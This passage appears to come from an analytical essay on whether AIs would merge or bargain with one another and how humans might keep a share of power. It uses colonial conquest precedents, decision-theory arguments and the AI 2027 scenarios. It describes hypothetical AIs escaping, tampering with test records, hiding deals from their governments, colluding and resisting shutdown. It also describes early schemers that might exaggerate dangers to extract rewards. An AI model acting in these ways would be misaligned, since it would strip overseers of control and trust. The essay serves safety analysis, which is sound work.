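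The Spanish conquest of Mexico fits the picture of cooperating colonizers even less well. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies for the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. So about 99 percent of his army came from the peoples that Spain went on to rule. The Spanish later betrayed these allies and broke their treaties with them. Francisco Pizarro's forces in Peru would probably not have survived the siege of Cuzco in 1536 without Andean allies.

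To conquer the Aztecs, Cortés needed local people who hated them more than they feared him, not an agreement with a rival European power. Humans may face the same danger from AIs whether or not the AIs merge. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, more than a dozen governments start using the escaped Agent-4 because they fear American domination.

The comparison also leaves out some advantages that humans would have. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico, and AIs would not automatically bring a plague, although they might make one. The Aztecs couldn't reach Spain, whereas humans own the power stations and data centres that AIs run on, at least to begin with. Humans also train the AIs and so can influence what they want, while no native nation had any influence over what the Spanish wanted.

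*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* considers whether the weaker side could have got better terms by fighting well in a few early skirmishes and then suing for peace. It gives the Aztecs a poor chance of resisting Europe in the long run, largely because of disease. But if they had driven off the first invasion, they might have had time to learn about the Europeans and become a somewhat less junior trading partner. In Yudkowsky's argument, humans are shut out because they can't inspect AIs, so delay could help them a lot if they used it to learn how.

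### Would a rational AI reward the people who released it?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would give humans a share because it understands decision theory. They reason that an AI that keeps bargains with other AIs would also honour one with the people who built it. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks they misunderstand why a sophisticated AI keeps a bargain. In his view, it does so because being the kind of agent that keeps the bargain gets it more of what it wants.

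Suppose people have locked up a paperclip AI and will release it in exchange for half the universe. They study its program, decide that it has a 50 percent chance of keeping its word, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe sounds good. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the AI loses nothing by breaking its word and gets twice as many paperclips. The people have behaved like the program that gives to everyone, which PrudentBot exploits.

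For the bargain to work, the people would have to release the AI only if it would keep its side. They would need to understand its mind well enough to predict a choice it would make in the distant future, and to rule out any hidden part that could change that choice. Soares thought that people who could do all this could probably build an AI that shared their goals, and wouldn't need the bargain. He also expected them to fail much earlier, either because the AI manipulated them or because they rushed to release it before a competitor released another. If several AIs were waiting for release, one of them might also offer the paperclip AI a deal that required it to give up less.

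Soares extended the argument to very small shares. A single star system is perhaps one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within reach. Giving up even that much makes sense only if the AI sees at least a one in 10²⁴ chance that its release depended on doing so. He thought a superintelligence could become sure enough that its release hadn't depended on this, which would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses all landing heads.

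One critic accepted that humans won't get a large share through decision theory, but thought Soares and Yudkowsky were wrong to rule out a tiny one. An AI that cares about humans even slightly might set aside a tiny part of its resources for them even if it owes them nothing. Soares's argument is a good reason not to expect AIs to owe humans a share, but we can't use it to predict what the AIs will care about.

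### An AI that bargains for humans

Humans don't need to take part in the negotiations if one of the AIs wants what is good for humans. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI takes over, humans have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If ten AIs share power and their chances are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one shares those values.

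On average, friendly AIs hold a tenth of the power in both cases. Having ten AIs is better for humans only if they value a tenth of the universe at much more than a tenth of the whole, as most people probably would. The AIs' chances of being friendly might also not be independent. If all the developers use similar training methods, the ten AIs might all be friendly or all be hostile, and the chance that at least one is friendly could fall back towards 10 percent.

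A friendly AI that merges must bargain over the form of the successor's goal as well as its own weight, because a weight doesn't guarantee an equal share. Suppose there are 1,000 planets. The Astronomer values every planet of telescopes equally. A second AI, the Guardian, represents humans, who care much more about their first few planets than about later ones. Their successor maximizes

*U = (planets for telescopes) + 250 × log(planets for humans)*

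With a natural logarithm, the successor gives humans planets until they have 250, when another planet is worth as much to it covered in telescopes. That is a quarter of the total. But the human share changes if the successor later finds more planets or loses some, and it changes differently from a treaty that gives humans a fixed quarter:

| Total planets | Humans get from the merged agent | Humans get from the treaty |
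|---|---|---|
| 300 | 250 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 500 |

The merged agent protects humans very well against bad luck but gives them no share of later discoveries. This could be a reasonable deal given what the Guardian values, but it would be a poor one if human ambitions grew and the merged agent kept the old formula.

Humans might also do well if no AI is fully on their side but each cares about them a little. The reader who disputed Ruthenis's history suggested that partly aligned AIs would naturally form a coalition around humanity, much as the Allies united around democracy in the Second World War.

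A merger can benefit humans even when every AI cares more about a private goal than about human welfare. Suppose ten equally strong AIs each give human welfare a weight of 0.2 and a different private goal a weight of 0.8. Suppose also that a unit of resources serves every goal equally well, no matter how much that goal has already received. If the AIs divide the resources, each spends its tenth entirely on its private goal. If they merge into one successor that weights them equally, human welfare gets 0.2 from all ten, or 2 in total, while each private goal gets 0.8 from a single AI, so the successor spends everything on human welfare.

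Each AI prefers this result by its own standards, because spending all the resources on a goal it weights at 0.2 is worth more to it than spending a tenth of them on a goal it weights at 0.8. With these weights, five AIs are enough. An enforceable contract could achieve the same result, so the benefit comes from cooperation rather than from merging. But the AIs would have to care about the same thing. Their small concerns don't add up if one wants as many humans as possible and another wants humans to be obedient.

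### The price of caring about deaths

Humans lose a lot of space in the 2026 scenario because Elara-3 dreads war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, shortly before they ask for three-quarters of space. In Fearon's model, Elara-3 should concede at most a share equal to their chance of winning plus what it would lose by fighting. On that estimate, accepting the deal makes sense only if a war would be at least as bad for Elara-3 as losing another 65 percent of space.

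Most of that loss would come from human deaths and the risk of losing everything. Vaccines and shelters could therefore improve the terms of a deal even if nobody used them. If they halved the loss, the most Elara-3 should concede would fall from 75 percent to 42.5 percent. Agent-4 has the opposite incentive, and in the scenario it works with terrorist groups to make viruses.

In *AI 2027*, neither of the AIs that merge wants humans to survive, and their successor kills nearly everyone. In the later scenario, Elara-3 represents humans in the negotiations, so they keep Earth and a quarter of space. The contrast illustrates how much a representative could matter, but the scenarios also differ in other ways. The second assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government reacts more competently, and its AIs end up with a shared enforcer instead of merging.

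Even in the better ending, most humans have no say. Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which decides that the deal is the only way forward. An AI that bargains for "humans" may therefore be bargaining for one government. The public hears about an arms control treaty but not about the division of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't tell their host governments about it either, and the Chinese government learns too late that Deep-2 has betrayed it.

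The White House can refuse the deal but can't check it very well. Earlier tests of Elara-3 and Agent-4 gave ambiguous results because Agent-4 had tampered with its records and cast suspicion on Elara-3. Later tests made Elara-3 look more trustworthy but didn't prove that it was. The Americans are relying on an adviser whose mind they can't fully read to describe an agreement with two other AIs, whose minds they can't read either. They also have limited time to refuse, because withdrawing becomes much harder once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's chips.

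### Keeping a hand on the switch

Humans would be in a stronger position if the bargaining AIs were corrigible, meaning that humans could still correct them or shut them down. But Dai worried that a corrigible AI may be unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible or is corrigible in a different way.

The weighted sum helps explain why. Suppose the Astronomer is corrigible because it is completely indifferent to whether humans switch it off. The Forester isn't corrigible, because it can't plant trees once it is switched off. When their successor decides whether to prevent a shutdown, the Astronomer's part of the sum is the same either way, so the Forester's part determines the choice and the successor resists. It resists even if the Forester's weight is only 1 percent.

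The Astronomer would be hard to build. The philosopher Elliott Thornley cites two theorems showing that agents that meet a few conditions that seem harmless will usually have a preference about when they are shut down. He hopes to use ideas from decision theory to design agents that avoid the problem. Yudkowsky reported that his institute had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let humans shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. He compared training a very capable AI to be corrigible with teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 is 555. The system might learn the exception but would probably drop it on unfamiliar problems.

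The two AIs could instead build a successor with an off switch it can't block. The Forester would still have reason to refuse. If humans have a 5 percent chance of using the switch each year, the successor has only a 36 percent chance of still running after 20 years. Suppose the Forester's trees count only if they are still standing then, and a shutdown would mean losing them. If the Forester expected to get 40 percent of the land by fighting, it would reject the merger even if the successor pursued only the Forester's goal.

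AIs that answer to different people have a milder problem. If one is corrigible to Washington and the other to Beijing, their successor could have a switch that works only when both governments agree. Each government would lose the power to act alone, but both might accept that. Dai's claim is therefore less convincing when every party's overseers can negotiate. Overseers could also order a corrigible AI to join a merger whose successor has no switch, which would permanently give up their veto.

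Dai warned that if merging makes AIs more powerful, a safety method that prevents merging puts the safest AIs at a competitive disadvantage. In the earlier three-way contest, the strongest AI's chance of winning fell from 47 to 31 percent when the other two merged without it. If that AI were the corrigible one, its overseers would face great pressure to give up their control so that it could merge too.

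The same refusal could keep power divided among several AIs if enough of them were corrigible. Suppose two corrigible AIs have strengths of 40 each, and a third AI that answers to nobody has a strength of 20. The third AI has no one to merge with unless the overseers allow it. Under the same formula, which squares each side's strength, its chance of winning a general conflict is about 11 percent. Corrigibility puts a developer at a disadvantage if it alone insists on it, but it could slow merging if most powerful AIs had it. It would work better still if no government expected another to let its AI merge first.

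### Giving AIs a reason to deal with humans

Humans could also try to make peace attractive to AIs that have different goals. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and misaligned AIs will be in a prisoner's dilemma by default, with each side tempted to permanently disable or destroy the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small, profitable trades, which neither side would want to lose.

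Suppose a human society and an AI each get a payoff of 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if they fight. If one attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, peace gives each side 5, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But each would still do better to attack if it expected an attack, so each also needs some confidence that the other will stay peaceful.

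A merger could undo this. The AI trades with humans because they have things it lacks, such as mines and chip factories. If it merges with an AI that already runs its own, trade with humans might add only 0.5. Peace is then worth 3.5 and a surprise attack is still worth 4, so the original dilemma returns. The attack might be worth even more, because the merged agent is stronger.

Rights could also make mergers easier. An AI that can own property and sign contracts can lawfully transfer everything it has to a successor. A legislature could grant AIs other rights but forbid such transfers, much as competition law lets companies trade but blocks some takeovers. It could also make a successor responsible for its makers' promises, just as a company formed by a merger normally inherits the debts of both. If the Astronomer owed humans ten telescopes' worth of electricity, the successor would then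 owe it. But both AIs would gain by leaving that debt out of the successor's goal, so they would include it only if humans could still enforce the law after the merger or if one of the AIs cared about keeping its word.

A different kind of deal would come earlier, while AIs are still weak enough to need human help. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has considered making agreements with early AIs that secretly have goals of their own. Such an AI might admit to having these goals, or help humans control later models, in return for a reward. It has some reason to accept, because a more capable successor with different goals might leave it with nothing. Redwood's case relies on the idea that two misaligned AIs are unlikely to have the same goals.

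One reader doubted this premise and worried that an early AI could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get a better reward or to make humans stop their research. Humans might struggle to detect the exaggeration, since they would be asking the AI about a model that didn't exist yet.

Even if AIs have different goals, they could agree to merge on a compromise, and that possibility weakens the deal humans offer an early AI. Suppose humans offer it 2 percent of future resources, and the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance they will be able and willing to deliver. The offer is then worth 1.2 percent. The AI might instead keep quiet and hope that a later AI will reward it with a 5 percent share in a merged successor. If it puts the chance of that at 10 percent, keeping quiet is worth only 0.5 percent, and it should take the humans' offer. If it could verify the later AI's promise and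 was 90 percent sure of getting the share, keeping quiet would be worth 4.5 percent, more than the humans' offer.

The early AI would be the weaker party in any such merger, so it would have the same trouble checking a stronger AI that DeepCent-2 has with Agent-5. That makes human offers more competitive. Humans could strengthen their offers by writing the rewards into law, giving part of them in advance and keeping their promises to the first AIs that come forward. They would have to do this before AIs become good at checking one another.
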